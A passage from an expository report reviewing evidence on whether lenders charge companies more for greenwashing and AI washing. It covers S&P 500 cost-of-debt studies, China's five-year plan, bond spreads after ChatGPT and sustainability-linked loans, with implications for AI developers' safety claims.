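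This disagreement can hide a borrowing-cost penalty for greenwashing, because lenders may judge a company by different information from the researcher's. If only half the variation in the measured gap reflects the gap lenders perceive, and the rest is random error, a study will estimate a true penalty of 12 basis points per unit as 6. The error can also be systematic. CDP's grades produce wider gaps for companies in flagship indices, which are large and usually borrow cheaply. A study that used those grades and ignored size could conclude that greenwashing lowers borrowing costs.

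### What 411 American companies paid

Taddeo and colleagues most directly compare this gap with the cost of debt across companies. They studied 411 members of the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed US companies, from 2014 to 2023. They compared each company's cost of debt with its gap from the year before, which left 3,322 yearly observations. The cost of debt averaged 2.54% after tax.

Their model separates lasting differences between companies from changes within a company:

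**cost of debtᵢₜ = β₀ + β_W (gapᵢₜ − average gapᵢ) + β_B average gapᵢ + controls + uᵢ + εᵢₜ**

Here i is the company, t is the year, uᵢ is a part of the company's cost of debt that stays constant over time, and εᵢₜ is the remaining error. Suppose a company's gap is 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in three successive years, for an average of 1.0. The between-firm coefficient, β_B, compares its usual cost of debt with that of companies with a different average gap. The within-firm coefficient, β_W, shows whether it pays more to borrow in the year after its gap was 1.2 than in the year after its gap was 0.8. The controls cover company finances, industry and year.

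The results were similar across several versions of the model. The coefficients below are in percentage points of after-tax cost per unit of the gap, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Between firms | Within a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.091 (0.027) | −0.039 (0.026) |
| Gap from percentile ranks | 0.330 (0.093) | −0.077 (0.086) |
| Performance score marked down for scandals | 0.068 (0.025) | −0.033 (0.020) |
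| Model that allows for reverse causation | 0.098 (0.045) | −1.576 (1.025) |
| Samples matched on financial traits | 0.111 to 0.121 (0.031 to 0.032) | −0.030 to −0.007 (0.035 to 0.042) |

Companies' average gaps had a standard deviation of 0.652. In the main model, a company whose average gap was one standard deviation larger than another's paid 0.091 × 0.652 = 0.059 percentage points more, or about 6 basis points. On $10 billion of debt, that is roughly $6 million a year after tax. The percentile version has a much larger coefficient, but its units are smaller and the result is again about 6 basis points.

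The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from about 2.5 to 9.4 basis points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect is small compared with those of ordinary financial differences between companies. A one-standard-deviation difference in debt relative to assets is associated with a difference of about 18 basis points, and a one-standard-deviation difference in profitability with about 35.

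The effect within a company is not significant, and the confidence interval rules out all but a small increase in borrowing costs. Even at the upper end of the interval, 0.012, a company whose gap widened by a full unit would pay only about 1 basis point more the following year. Taddeo and colleagues conclude that lenders treat greenwashing as a lasting trait of a company and give little weight to yearly changes.

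### Do the 6 basis points measure a penalty?

Bloomberg estimates a company's cost of debt, and the estimate does not always come from the company's own bonds. If a company has no yield curve, Bloomberg uses the average yield above government bonds for companies with the same credit rating. If the company has no rating either, Bloomberg treats it as BBB+.

If two A-rated companies lack their own curves, Bloomberg assigns both the same yield premium, even if investors charge the one that greenwashes 20 basis points more than the honest one. The recorded costs of such companies differ only if their ratings, mix of short and long debt, or tax rates differ. These costs can therefore reflect a penalty from rating agencies but not one from bond investors alone. They also barely respond to a change in a company's reputation unless its rating changes, which may help explain why the within-firm effect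 is close to zero. None of the checks by Taddeo and colleagues separates companies with their own curves from those without.

Tax rates also affect the comparison, because the study measures borrowing costs after tax and does not control for tax rates. A company that borrows at 4% has an after-tax cost of 3.4% if its tax rate is 15%, and 3.0% if its tax rate is 25%. That difference of 40 basis points is due entirely to tax, and it is almost seven times the estimated greenwashing effect. This would bias the result only if companies that greenwash more tend to pay lower tax rates, which is possible if the same companies are aggressive in both their environmental claims and their tax planning. At the US federal rate of 21%, the estimated effect of 6 basis points after tax corresponds to about 7.5 before tax, close to what Hussain and colleagues found for new bonds.

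A larger problem is that lenders may be charging only for poor performance, as they did with developer C. The formula for the gap shows how much this could explain. Suppose lenders charge b for each standard deviation of worse performance and ignore disclosure completely. Write D and P for the standardised disclosure and performance scores, and ρ for the correlation between them. A simple regression of borrowing costs on the gap, D − P, then gives:

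**slope = Cov(−bP, D − P) / Var(D − P) = b(1 − ρ) / 2(1 − ρ) = b/2**

The regression finds a greenwashing penalty half as large as what lenders charge for poor performance. If we ignore the controls, a charge of only 18 basis points for each standard deviation of worse performance would produce the whole coefficient of 0.091.

Researchers could test this by entering disclosure and performance as separate regression variables. If lenders punish overstatement, a company that discloses more should pay more than an equally clean company that discloses less. The opposite may be true, since Taddeo and colleagues cite research from several countries in which companies that disclose more borrow more cheaply, including work on 15 EU countries by Eliwa, Aboud and Saleh (2019). Their regressions therefore don't fully support their conclusion that lenders charge for the mismatch between disclosure and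 performance, rather than for poor performance alone.

Other lasting traits could have the same effect. A company with a long history of lawsuits may hire a large sustainability department to repair its image, while lenders charge it more because of the lawsuits. Matching companies on size, debt and profitability cannot remove this difference, because the matching does not include lawsuits. The model that allows for reverse causation addresses another possibility, that expensive debt leaves a company with less money for environmental work. But it relies partly on the average gap of other companies in the same industry, and whatever widens the gap across an industry may also directly affect borrowing costs in that industry.

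The sample leaves out some of the companies lenders would most want to avoid. Taddeo and colleagues chose companies that were in the S&P 500 in 2023 and used their data back to 2014. A company that greenwashed in 2015, lost its lenders' trust and shrank enough to drop out of the index by 2020 does not appear. The estimate could therefore understate the true penalty, particularly for sudden changes within a company.

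The within-firm result matters most for a company deciding whether to exaggerate. It suggests that a developer that began overstating its safety work this year would not face higher borrowing costs next year. The model measures effects only one year ahead, so lenders might still respond after several years. But a penalty five years away would do little to deter a company that needs to raise most of its money in the next two.

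### Studies that measure conduct directly

Some researchers avoid disclosure scores and test whether lenders reward actual work. *Funding the Fittest?* (Boermans, Bun and van der Straten, 2024), a working paper from the Dutch central bank, covers 3,313 corporate bonds from 2016 to 2021. Companies whose emissions relative to revenue were one standard deviation higher paid 48.4 basis points more. Innovation could reduce this premium. For a company with average emissions relative to revenue, a one standard deviation increase in the green share of its patents was associated with a spread that was 13.6 basis points lower.

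Patents are useful evidence of real work because a company must develop something before patenting it, and outsiders can count them. Patenting in general did not explain the discount, which was stronger under a stricter definition that counted only patents for cleaner energy. The discount was also larger on bonds closer to repayment, perhaps because their issuers will soon have to raise money from investors again.

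But most companies could expect a difference smaller than 13.6 basis points. One standard deviation of the green share is 1.8 percentage points of a company's patents, while the green share itself was 1.3% or less in nine out of ten observations. The calculation also assumes a company with average emissions, and a few heavy emitters pull that average to more than five times the median. The yields are for bonds that investors already hold, so they do not show that the companies paid less when they borrowed.

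Boermans and colleagues also found that European institutional investors, such as insurers and pension funds, wanted more of the bonds of dirty companies that innovate. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a bond held by European investors increased the discount by only about 2.6 basis points. Banks' holdings made no significant difference to bond spreads.

These results show that bond investors can respond to costly, checkable work. They also make the simpler explanation of the 6 basis points more plausible, because investors who charge 48 basis points for a standard deviation of emissions could well charge 18 for poor ESG performance. The comparison is loose because emissions differ most between industries, and Taddeo and colleagues control for industry.

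MSCI's *The Financial Materiality of Sustainability Risk in Credit Markets* similarly reports that between 2015 and 2024, bonds with low ESG ratings had wider spreads than bonds with high ratings, even after adjusting for credit quality, maturity and ease of trading. The difference was largest for euro junk bonds. MSCI sells ESG ratings, so it has an interest in showing that they matter to lenders. A low rating also does not mean that a company has exaggerated anything.

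Checking whether companies keep their promises is a better way to separate overstatement from poor conduct. MSCI's *Costs or Benefits of Keeping Decarbonization Promises* (2025) compares the spreads of companies on track to meet their emissions targets with those of companies that are off track or have no target. The last two groups are the most useful to compare, because only the off-track companies have made a promise they are failing to keep. If an off-track company has a wider spread than a company with no target but similar emissions and finances, the difference is hard to explain by emissions. A company can also fall behind because its target is difficult, or stay on track because its target is weak, so researchers have to account for how much each company promised.

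*The impact of ESG on the cost of debt in nonfinancial firms*, a master's thesis on European companies, found no significant relationship between ESG performance and borrowing costs, and the result held across different samples, methods and measures of those costs. It cites a review of 31 studies that called the evidence "decidedly mixed". Mandatory reporting may have made European companies' scores more alike, or the economic turmoil of the period may have obscured small differences. If European lenders do ignore these scores, poor ESG performance is a less convincing explanation for a greenwashing penalty there, and so is the idea that lenders compare the scores with companies' claims.

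Researchers could not repeat the American comparison for AI developers, because too few of them borrow. With 411 companies, the standard error on a one standard deviation difference in the gap was just under 2 basis points. With ten developers and the same noise per company, the standard error would be about 11 basis points, and a penalty would have to exceed 22 basis points to be distinguishable from chance. That is almost four times the penalty Taddeo and colleagues estimated. Ten companies are also too few to control for the many other differences between them.

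## Natural experiments: when a policy change makes lenders look

Comparing borrowing costs across companies cannot easily separate the effect of false claims from that of other lasting traits, such as a history of lawsuits, that also make lenders charge more. A sudden policy change can help because these traits are the same just before and after it. If borrowing costs then rise only for companies that exaggerate, the traits alone cannot explain the increase.

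### Difference-in-differences

Suppose companies that exaggerate pay 1.60% on their debt before a new policy and 1.50% after it, while honest companies pay 1.90% and then 1.65%. Economists subtract one change from the other:

**(1.50 − 1.60) − (1.65 − 1.90) = −0.10 + 0.25 = 0.15 percentage points**

The policy cost the exaggerators 15 basis points by this method, which is called difference-in-differences. Their rates fell and are still lower than those of honest companies, but they missed most of the drop that the others got.

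The answer is right only if the exaggerators' costs would also have fallen by 25 basis points without the policy. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers check whether the two groups' costs moved together in earlier years. Suppose the gap between those costs was already shrinking by 3 basis points a year, and the years studied after the policy are on average five years later than those studied before it. Then the old trend accounts for all 15 basis points.

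### The Federal Trade Commission in 2012

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, acted to curb misleading environmental claims. Hussain and colleagues used this as a natural experiment in their study of 3,810 bonds. It is a better test of greenwashing's effect than the Paris agreement, which gave lenders a reason to charge polluters more whatever they said about themselves. A rule about advertising gives lenders no new reason to charge honest polluters more, so if spreads widened after 2012 for companies that exaggerated their environmental record relative to those that didn't, lenders were probably charging for the exaggeration. The team concluded from this test that greenwashing causes higher bond costs, according to EMLV, a French business school where Hussain presented the work.

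The study's best-known figure, 7 basis points, comes from a comparison of all its bonds, not from this test. Among companies with similar finances, the difference was 14.7 basis points. It fell to 12.7 when Hussain and colleagues also accounted for the bond's rating, size and maturity and the number of analysts following the company, and to 7.3 when they compared only within industries and years. They put the extra cost at $0.36 million a year, which implies a typical bond of about $490 million. Because the estimate holds the credit rating constant, it leaves out any harm greenwashing does to the rating.

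Hussain and colleagues describe the FTC's enforcement against green marketing as lax. The 2012 action may therefore have drawn lenders' attention to green claims more than it raised the fines they expected. A second attempt to establish cause is less convincing. It relies partly on whether a company has its headquarters in a Democratic-leaning state, and assumes that this affects spreads only through greenwashing. But such states may also enforce environmental law more strictly, and Seltzer, Starks and Zhu found that strict enforcement affects polluters' spreads directly.

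The study also tests two reasons why lenders might charge greenwashers more, the first of which is legal cost. Companies with wider gaps later paid more in environmental penalties, and the link was about two and a half times as strong over three years as over one, so lenders who charged extra when the bond was sold were right to expect penalties. But regulators impose these penalties mostly for what a company does to the environment, and an honest polluter would pay them too, so this result does not show that lenders price the false claim.

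The other reason is disagreement among rating agencies. Environmental reports are mostly voluntary and follow no common standard, so agencies have to use more judgment to interpret them, and their ratings of greenwashers differ more. An investor who sees BBB- from one agency and BB+ from another cannot tell whether the bond is investment grade, and asks for more interest. This may also help explain why the greenwashing effect is larger near the investment-grade cutoff and for companies that outsiders know little about. An agency that tried to weigh an AI developer's safety policy would face a similar difficulty.

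Al Sharmah (2024) found a comparable change in bank lending. Across 38 countries between 2005 and 2019, banks charged greenwashers more, but only after the Paris Agreement took effect in 2016. The extra charge was larger for borrowers followed by few analysts and in countries with few environmental groups, which suggests that banks worry most about greenwashing where few others are checking for it. But Al Sharmah defines greenwashers as companies that disclose their milder environmental impacts and conceal the worst ones. After Paris, banks may have charged these companies more because of the environmental damage itself, not because they concealed it.

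### AI washing and China's five-year plan

Xu and colleagues use difference-in-differences to study exaggerated claims about AI capability. The policy change is China's 14th Five-Year Plan, released in 2021. The previous plan mentioned intelligent technology only occasionally, while the new one put AI first among seven frontier technologies. The new plan set no penalties for companies that exaggerate.

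To identify the exaggerators, they estimated how much each company would normally say about AI, given its patents:

**ln(1 + AI words) = α₀ + α₁ ln(1 + AI patents) + company traits + industry + residual**

The residual is the AI talk that patents and the model's other variables do not explain. If the model predicts 19 AI terms in an annual report and the report contains 53, the residual is ln(54/20), or about 1, after adding one to each count. Xu and colleagues averaged each company's residuals from 2015 to 2020 and classed it as an AI washer if the average was above zero. These years all preceded the plan, so no company could change groups in response to it. Unexplained talk was fairly stable, with 73% of companies in the top third still there a year later.

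The sample contains 34,924 yearly observations of Chinese listed companies from 2015 to 2024, with an average debt cost of 1.69%. After the plan, the debt cost of AI washers rose by 19.3 basis points relative to other companies in the simplest model. The estimate fell to 14.4 with controls for company finances, and to 12.5 when separate trends for each industry and province were added. The 95% confidence interval for the last estimate is about 5 to 20 basis points. The increase was larger for companies that exaggerated more, rising from 7 basis points for the mildest third of AI washers, which could be due to chance, to 12.5 for the middle third and 18 for the worst third.

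AI washers borrowed at rates 30 to 40 basis points lower than other companies before the plan, and 10 to 15 basis points lower afterwards. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the change as the loss of a privilege, and they cite Liu and Li (2026), who found that AI washing made bank loans easier to get. A company with 1 billion yuan of liabilities and a 35-basis-point advantage saved 3.5 million yuan a year, or 21 million over the six years before the plan. It never had to give this back, because its borrowing costs stayed below average even after 2021. Other differences between the two groups probably explain part of the 35 points, but companies still had a clear incentive to exaggerate.

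Lenders also lent less to AI washers, whose new borrowing fell by more, in standardised terms, than their debt cost rose. This matters for studies of AI developers because a lender who doubts a developer's claims may offer a smaller loan at the usual rate, and comparing spreads would then show no penalty.

### Exaggeration or early ambition

Xu and colleagues take subsidies and rule-breaking as signs of exaggeration, but both were only slightly more common among companies with more unexplained talk. For each unit of this unexplained talk (the residual), a company was 3.7 percentage points more likely to receive an innovation subsidy the next year and 1.3 points more likely to breach regulations. Regulators were no more likely to question the company the next year, but slightly more likely the year after.

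The subsidies are weak evidence of deception, since officials might rightly support a company at an early stage. The patents are stronger evidence. In the years before the plan, companies with more unexplained talk about AI obtained fewer AI patents the following year and talked about AI even more. After the plan, AI washers increased their patents faster than other companies. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a response to pressure from lenders, but the same pattern would appear if some of these companies had been describing real projects that took several years to produce a patent.

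A company can also use AI well without inventing any. A retailer that buys a forecasting system from a supplier and describes it accurately may talk about AI often but have no patents, so the formula counts it as an AI washer. Xu and colleagues tried several alternatives. The estimate was 11.0 basis points when they excluded software and telecommunications companies, which often keep their methods secret, and 10.1 when they counted patent applications instead of granted patents. These checks help with secrecy and the delay in granting patents, but they don't stop the formula from misclassifying companies like the retailer.

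### When the penalty grows or disappears

The penalty depended heavily on what else lenders knew about a company and on the company's connections. Xu and colleagues split the sample in several ways and estimated the rise in debt cost, in basis points, for each part.

| Trait of the company before the plan | Weak or absent | Strong or present |
|---|---|---|
| Other inventors cite its patents | 20.2 | 4.3 |
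| Patents in newly emerging fields | 21.5 | 6.0 |
| Ties to historical merchant guilds | 19.3 | 7.0 |
| Chair or chief executive has been a government official | 24.1 | −5.0 |

None of the estimates in the last column differs clearly from zero. Companies with patents that others cited paid little penalty for exaggerating, perhaps because lenders had better evidence of their ability than the annual report. Companies led by a current or former official, about a third of the sample, paid no penalty. Lenders may have expected the government to help these companies in a crisis, much as investors once expected it to rescue large banks. Having a bank branch within three kilometres also reduced the penalty, from about 31 to 12 basis points, possibly because local bankers knew the company well enough not to rely on its reports.

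Managers' shareholdings had the opposite effect. The estimates imply a penalty of 8 basis points where managers own no shares and 19 where they own 30%. Xu and colleagues suggest that lenders assume a manager with a large stake understood the exaggeration and stood to gain from it. Analysts' attention also increased the penalty, from about 8 basis points for a company that no analyst follows to 16 or 17 for one with ten. This conflicts with Al Sharmah's finding that banks charged greenwashers more where fewer analysts were watching. Analysts may both reduce general uncertainty about a company and make a particular exaggeration easier to notice.

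### Attention or punishment

Xu and colleagues argue that lenders charged more because they had begun to pay attention. Before 2021, few lenders had much to gain from comparing a company's claims about AI with its patent records. After the government made AI a national priority, a borrower's real ability in AI mattered more to its future, so checking became worthwhile.

Their main evidence is that official punishment did not clearly increase the penalty for AI washing. Companies that broke regulations paid 11 basis points more for debt, and those that regulators questioned paid 19 more, whether or not they had exaggerated. But for companies that broke regulations, the confidence interval for the change in the AI-washing penalty runs from about −11 to 20 basis points, so the penalty could have doubled without the study detecting it. Attention and punishment are also hard to separate in principle,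 since a lender may start checking claims because it expects regulators to do so later.

If attention was the cause, the result offers hope that lenders will scrutinise AI developers without being told to. Lenders would still need a reason to examine the developers' claims and a record to compare them with.

### Was the advantage already shrinking?

The Chinese estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends, and the evidence for it is mixed. Xu and colleagues compared the two groups' debt costs in 2017, 2018 and 2019 with those in 2020 and found no significant differences in trend. They also reassigned the AI-washer label at random 1,000 times, and none of these assignments produced an effect as large as the actual estimate. This test makes chance an unlikely explanation but cannot rule out a trend that began before the plan.

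The yearly figures from Xu and colleagues suggest a downward drift. Each unit of unexplained AI talk went with a debt cost that was 15.4 basis points lower in 2015, 11.6 lower in 2016, 9.0 lower in 2018 and 7.0 lower in 2020. A straight line through the six yearly values shows this advantage shrinking by about 1.4 basis points a year. As in the earlier example, the average year after the plan is five years later than the average year before it, so the same drift would have reduced the advantage by about 7 basis points without any plan. Xu and colleagues estimate that the plan reduced it by 7.0 basis points per unit.

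The plan may still have had an effect despite this match. The yearly figures compare different companies, and the sample grew from 2,690 companies in 2015 to 3,835 in 2020, while the main estimate follows the same companies over time. But the test of earlier trends gives no separate estimate for 2015, when the advantage was widest. Leaving out 2020 raises the main estimate from 12.5 to 15.6 basis points. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to disruption from the pandemic, but a steady decline in the advantage would also raise the estimate, because 2020 is the pre-plan year most like the years after the plan.

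### What the debt cost includes

Xu and colleagues measure the overall cost of debt by dividing everything a company pays for financing, including bank fees, by all its liabilities, including unpaid supplier bills that bear no interest. If only half of a company's liabilities bear interest, a rise of 12.5 basis points in this ratio means a rise of 25 basis points on the money it borrows. The ratio can also rise when no lender charges more. A company with liabilities of 100, of which 40 are loans at 4%, has a debt cost of 1.6%. If suppliers withdraw 3.1 of credit and the company replaces it with a bank loan at the same 4%, its debt cost rises by about 12.5 basis points. The suppliers may have become more suspicious in that case, even though the bank's rate is unchanged.

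Because China's largest banks belong to the state, they may have responded to the plan by lending more cheaply to companies with real AI patents. Many of those companies are in the comparison group, so the AI washers' relative cost would rise even if their lenders had checked nothing. Xu and colleagues argue that the plan worked through information and did not direct credit. They also accounted for three other policies of the period (special support for small innovative companies, limits on property developers' debt, and rules on lending to polluters), and the estimate stayed between 10 and 13 basis points. These checks would not capture a general instruction to favour AI, or a general wish among bankers to do so.

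The evidence that AI washers lost their advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that the plan caused the loss by making lenders look more closely.

### What shareholders do with AI talk

American shareholders also reward AI talk at first. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, studied 721 listed US companies outside the technology sector. He measured talk by using a language model to find statements about the company's own AI work in executives' prepared remarks to investors. He measured action by the share of employees whose online résumés describe AI jobs. Talk about AI bought from others does not count, so a retailer that honestly describes using such AI is not mistaken for one that exaggerates. Within a given company, more AI talk did not lead to more AI staff over the next two years. AI staff predicted later patents, but AI talk did not.

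In a newer version, Li reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk raised a company's share price by 0.2% over three days, but within a year the gain had turned into a loss of 1.9%. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff had no immediate effect but was associated with a gain of 9.3% over 12 months. Companies talked much more about AI in the week before they sold new shares, without hiring more AI staff. Investors rewarded that talk roughly seven times as much as usual.

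That timing would be more valuable in the bond market. If bond investors are as easily impressed as shareholders, a company that talks up its AI just before selling $1 billion of ten-year fixed-rate bonds might pay an interest rate 10 basis points lower. It would save $10 million over the life of the bonds, even if investors changed their minds within a year. Li did not study bonds, so this is a guess about how bond investors behave.

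Chinese share prices follow a similar pattern. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found that companies that exaggerated their AI work outperformed for three to six months after making the claims, then underperformed over the next six. They compared the claims with patents as well as the pay of key technical staff and AI spending that companies record as an asset. Social security funds and large mutual funds noticed the exaggeration first, partly by visiting the companies, and sold shares. Analysts then lowered their ratings, and small investors sold too. Bank lenders can also visit companies, but small bondholders have little reason to pay for visits.

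### Bondholders and the release of ChatGPT

For American bonds, the closest natural experiment is the release of ChatGPT. Gandhi and colleagues found that spreads then widened for companies whose workers do tasks AI could take over. Their estimate of almost 8 basis points is larger than the 4 to 6 that earlier work found for shocks to policy uncertainty. Their finding passes several of the tests that leave doubts about the Chinese result. Spreads of more and less exposed companies moved together before the release, and a pretend release date one year earlier produced almost no effect. Spreads also widened for exposed companies after later releases of major AI models.

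Gandhi and colleagues calculate that the difference would cost exposed companies $1.39 billion a year on $1.74 trillion of bonds, though the companies would pay this only as they replaced old fixed-rate bonds with new ones.

The extra spread was smaller where the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price. Gandhi and colleagues treat such pay as a sign of good governance, but Chinese lenders seem to have punished exaggeration more where managers owned more shares. Li's results support the lenders' suspicion, at least about claims, because chief executives with the strongest share-price incentives talked more about AI after ChatGPT's release without hiring to match. A manager's stake may reassure lenders about how the company will handle a new technology but also give them reason to doubt what the manager says about it.

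Bond investors considered AI in this case without any government telling them to. But they could judge a company's exposure from the kinds of jobs it had, without relying on its managers' claims.

### From capability to safety

Safety work leaves fewer traces than work on AI capability, which outsiders can see in patents, specialised staff and, before long, products. A developer that delays a risky model for three months gets no patent for the delay, and outsiders may never hear of it. Li's method could be adapted to count safety researchers from their résumés, but the count would not show whether managers acted on their findings. The Chinese formula would be harder to adapt because it needs thousands of companies to establish how much talk is normal for a given amount of work, and only a few companies develop advanced AI.

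The correction would probably also be slower. Shareholders in both countries turned against empty AI talk within a year, but lenders cannot tell from a year without an accident whether a developer was careful or lucky.

The FTC's action is the most useful model for a future study because it changed the consequences of making a claim but not of causing harm. US AI safety laws that punish false statements could provide a similar test. A difference-in-differences study also needs borrowing costs from before the event, and AI developers have only a short history of borrowing. To use the next such event, researchers would need to record each developer's safety claims and safety staff before it happens. For China, Xu and colleagues could get comparable pre-event data from old annual reports and patent files.

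## Bank loans: private information and banks' own image

Bondholders who doubt a company's claims can do little more than read its reports and the news, while a bank can ask for internal records before it lends. Loans therefore help test why lenders might not charge a company more for exaggerating. If the reason is that they cannot detect the exaggeration, banks should charge more for it than bondholders do. If banks detect it and still charge nothing extra, making the truth easier to find will not be enough to raise borrowing costs for companies that exaggerate.

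### What a bank can find out

Sohel, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Banks Price ESG Performance?* that banks making a syndicated loan investigate the borrower beforehand and keep monitoring it afterward. They cite earlier work that found loan markets respond to changes in credit risk faster than bond markets.

Before lending, a bank can ask for management's forecasts and detailed accounts. The loan contract usually contains covenants, which are promises that give the lender certain rights if the borrower breaks them. Suppose a company promises to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings and to report the ratio every quarter. If the ratio reaches 4.2, the banks can demand repayment, or agree to wait in return for a wider spread or more collateral. The banks therefore see new figures regularly and can change the loan's price after a breach, while the holder of a fixed-rate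 bond can only keep it or sell it. A bank that has lent to the same company before can also compare its old forecasts with what happened.

A bank could examine safety claims in the same way. If an AI developer promises outside testing before every release, the bank can ask in confidence for the test reports on the developer's last five systems. But the bank will probably ask only if it thinks the answer affects repayment.

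Loan spreads are still an imperfect test of what banks know. A few lead banks do most of the investigating and largely set the price, while the other syndicate members typically rely on what the lead banks tell them (Dong, Hengge and colleagues, 2025, *Carbon Risk in Loan Pricing*). A bank may also charge a narrow spread to a company it distrusts because it hopes to earn fees from the company's next share sale.

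### Labels with hidden terms

Sustainability-linked loans, whose interest rate moves with the borrower's performance on agreed targets, separate what banks know from what the public knows. In 2019 Crown Holdings, a packaging company, took out a loan whose spread depends on a sustainability score from the rating firm Sustainalytics. The spread falls by 2.5 basis points if the score reaches 45 and by 5 if it reaches 50. It rises by 2.5 if the score drops below 30 and by 5 if it drops to 25. These adjustments are small for a lender. By comparison, the spread on a credit line that HP arranged in 2020 rises by 12.5 basis points if Standard & Poor's lowers HP's credit rating by one step.

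The banks in the syndicate know such terms, but outsiders often don't. Kim and colleagues collected 1,831 sustainability-linked loans from 2016 to 2021, worth $989 billion. They searched a loan database, press coverage and the borrowers' own reports for the terms, and scored each loan by how much the public could find out about them.

| Score | What the public can find out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the sustainability link |
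| 2 | That the loan is sustainability-linked, but no details |
| 3 | What the loan measures, such as carbon emissions |
| 4 | What it measures, and either the target or the size of the rate change |
| 5 | What it measures, the target and the size of the rate change |

Kim and colleagues count a loan as transparent if it scores 3 or more and as opaque if it scores less. Before the loan, borrowers in the two groups had almost the same average ESG score, about 64 out of 100, so it did not indicate which group would later do worse. After an opaque loan, the borrower's ESG score fell by 2.5 to 3 points relative to companies that never took such a loan, or about 30% of these borrowers' earlier lead over comparable companies. Borrowers with transparent loans kept their lead.

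A stricter test pairs each borrower with a similar company and each loan with a similar ordinary loan. The table shows the results, along with share price movements relative to the market from the day before the announcement to five days after it. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Outcome | Transparent loans | Opaque loans |
|---|---|---|
| Change in ESG score, points | 1.6 (0.7) | −1.8 (0.9) |
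| Difference in spread, basis points | −0.3 (3.2) | 1.7 (6.7) |
| Difference in total cost with fees, basis points | 8.2 (3.5) | 16.2 (8.8) |
| Share price movement, % | 0.5 (0.2) | −0.9 (0.5) |

Both groups paid more than they would have for an ordinary loan, because of fees rather than a wider spread. Estimates from the larger, unpaired sample are similar, at about 13 basis points for transparent loans and 18 for opaque ones.

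### Certificates and empty labels

Kim and colleagues conclude that large, creditworthy companies pay extra for loans that save them 5 basis points at best because they want the label. Borrowers' performance did not consistently improve after the loan, as it should have if the targets gave them a real incentive. Nor were the loans cheap, as they would have to be if banks were pressing them on reluctant customers. Some borrowers already perform well and use the loan as a certificate, so they publish the terms and keep up their performance. Others buy an empty label, hide the terms and let their performance slip.

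How companies use the money supports this reading. Just over half of the loans are credit lines, which a company can draw on when it needs cash. The adjustable spread applies only to the amount drawn. In the three years before an opaque loan, borrowers had drawn on average 9% of their credit lines, compared with 23% at similar companies, and they did not clearly draw more afterwards. Opaque loans average $432 million. If a company draws 9% of a credit line that size, an adjustment of 5 basis points changes its interest bill by about $19,000 a year, which is too little to justify reorganising a factory.

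Opaque borrowers may have lost some ESG points just for publishing less, since these scores partly reward disclosure. But their direct greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue also rose by about 29% relative to similar companies. The rise for transparent borrowers was about 13%, but both that rise and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. De Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella (2026), in *Do sustainable loans deliver?*, found no significant fall in emissions after sustainability-linked loans, whether or not the contract disclosed measurable targets. Borrowers with transparent targets did better only on environmental ratings. The study included just 44 transparent loans, but its results suggest that publishing the terms may improve a company's rating more than it reduces its emissions.

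Kim and colleagues did not find that banks charge a wider spread for an empty label. They could easily have missed a modest penalty, because the 95% confidence interval for opaque loans runs from about −11 to 15 basis points. The higher fees are not good evidence of a penalty either. Fees on opaque loans are 8 basis points higher than on transparent ones, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of borrower also pay these fees willingly for something they want, and the banks earn the money whether or not the label is deserved.

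Banks often already knew the companies that took opaque loans. About 59% of the lead banks on these loans had arranged another loan for the same company in the previous five years, compared with 51% on ordinary loans. Danisman, Oberoi and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Lending Relationships and the Effectiveness of Commitments in Sustainability-Linked Loans*, however, find that such relationships make sustainability incentives more effective. Shareholders knew less than the banks, but they could see that the details were missing, and they were the ones who marked down companies with opaque loans.

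### A discount for making a promise

In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Dong and colleagues studied what lenders charge for carbon emissions and how promises change the price. They combined US syndicated loans from 2010 to 2023 with emissions data for 2,746 companies. Borrowers at the 90th percentile of emissions relative to revenue paid 1 to 5 basis points more. That premium is small, but it is comparable to the extra 3 or so basis points paid by borrowers at the 90th percentile of default probability.

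Companies that had set a target for cutting emissions paid lower loan spreads. For a borrower at the 90th percentile of emissions, a target was associated with a spread about 19 basis points lower, and the discount was smaller for even heavier emitters. Companies that published their emissions or took out green or sustainability-linked loans also paid less. The discount for a target is several times the charge for emissions. It may therefore partly reflect other strengths of companies that set targets, even though the data include size, debt, profitability and default risk.

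Dong and colleagues cannot determine whether lenders give this discount to companies that miss their targets, because their measures record whether a company has a target and when it began, not whether the company met it. Suppose half of the high emitters with targets are meeting them. Lenders who can identify those companies might take 38 basis points off their spreads and nothing off the rest, while lenders who cannot might take 19 off for every company with a target. The average discount is 19 basis points in both cases, so it does not show whether lenders can identify the companies that meet their targets.

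High emitters with a target also invested about 6% more in buildings and equipment, which suggests that some of the promises were real. But a company can invest more and still miss its target. Researchers could add data on whether companies met their targets, as MSCI did for bonds.

Lenders that had committed to cut emissions through the Science Based Targets initiative, a scheme run by environmental organisations and the United Nations Global Compact, charged carbon-intensive borrowers more than other lenders did. They made up only 2% of the lenders in the sample, so most borrowers could probably borrow from other lenders instead.

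The extra charge for emissions rose until 2019 but was absent from the data for 2018 to 2023. Dong and colleagues attribute part of the decline to low interest rates during the pandemic and to US subsidies for low-carbon technology.

### Good borrowers and labelled loans

Two other results seem to conflict. In a sample of 3,466 loans from 2010 to 2023, Sohel and colleagues found that banks reward ESG performance. A one-standard-deviation increase in a borrower's ESG score was associated with a spread 10.64 basis points lower, which would save $532,000 a year on a $500 million loan. *The pricing of sustainable syndicated loans* (Alves, Gonçalo and Pinto, 2023) compared 712 sustainable loan tranches (the separately priced parts of a loan) with 24,250 ordinary ones and found no significant difference in spread.

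The two teams measured different things. Suppose the spread on a loan follows this rule:

**spread = base rate for the borrower's credit risk − a × ESG score − b × sustainable label**

Sohel and colleagues estimate *a*, the reward for a higher company score. One standard deviation is 19.7 points, so *a* is about 0.54 basis points per point. Alves and colleagues estimate *b*, the reward for attaching a label to the loan, and their estimate is not distinguishable from zero. Under this rule, a company with a score of 70 pays about 11 basis points less than an otherwise identical company with a score of 50, and either company pays the same spread on a sustainable loan as on an ordinary one.

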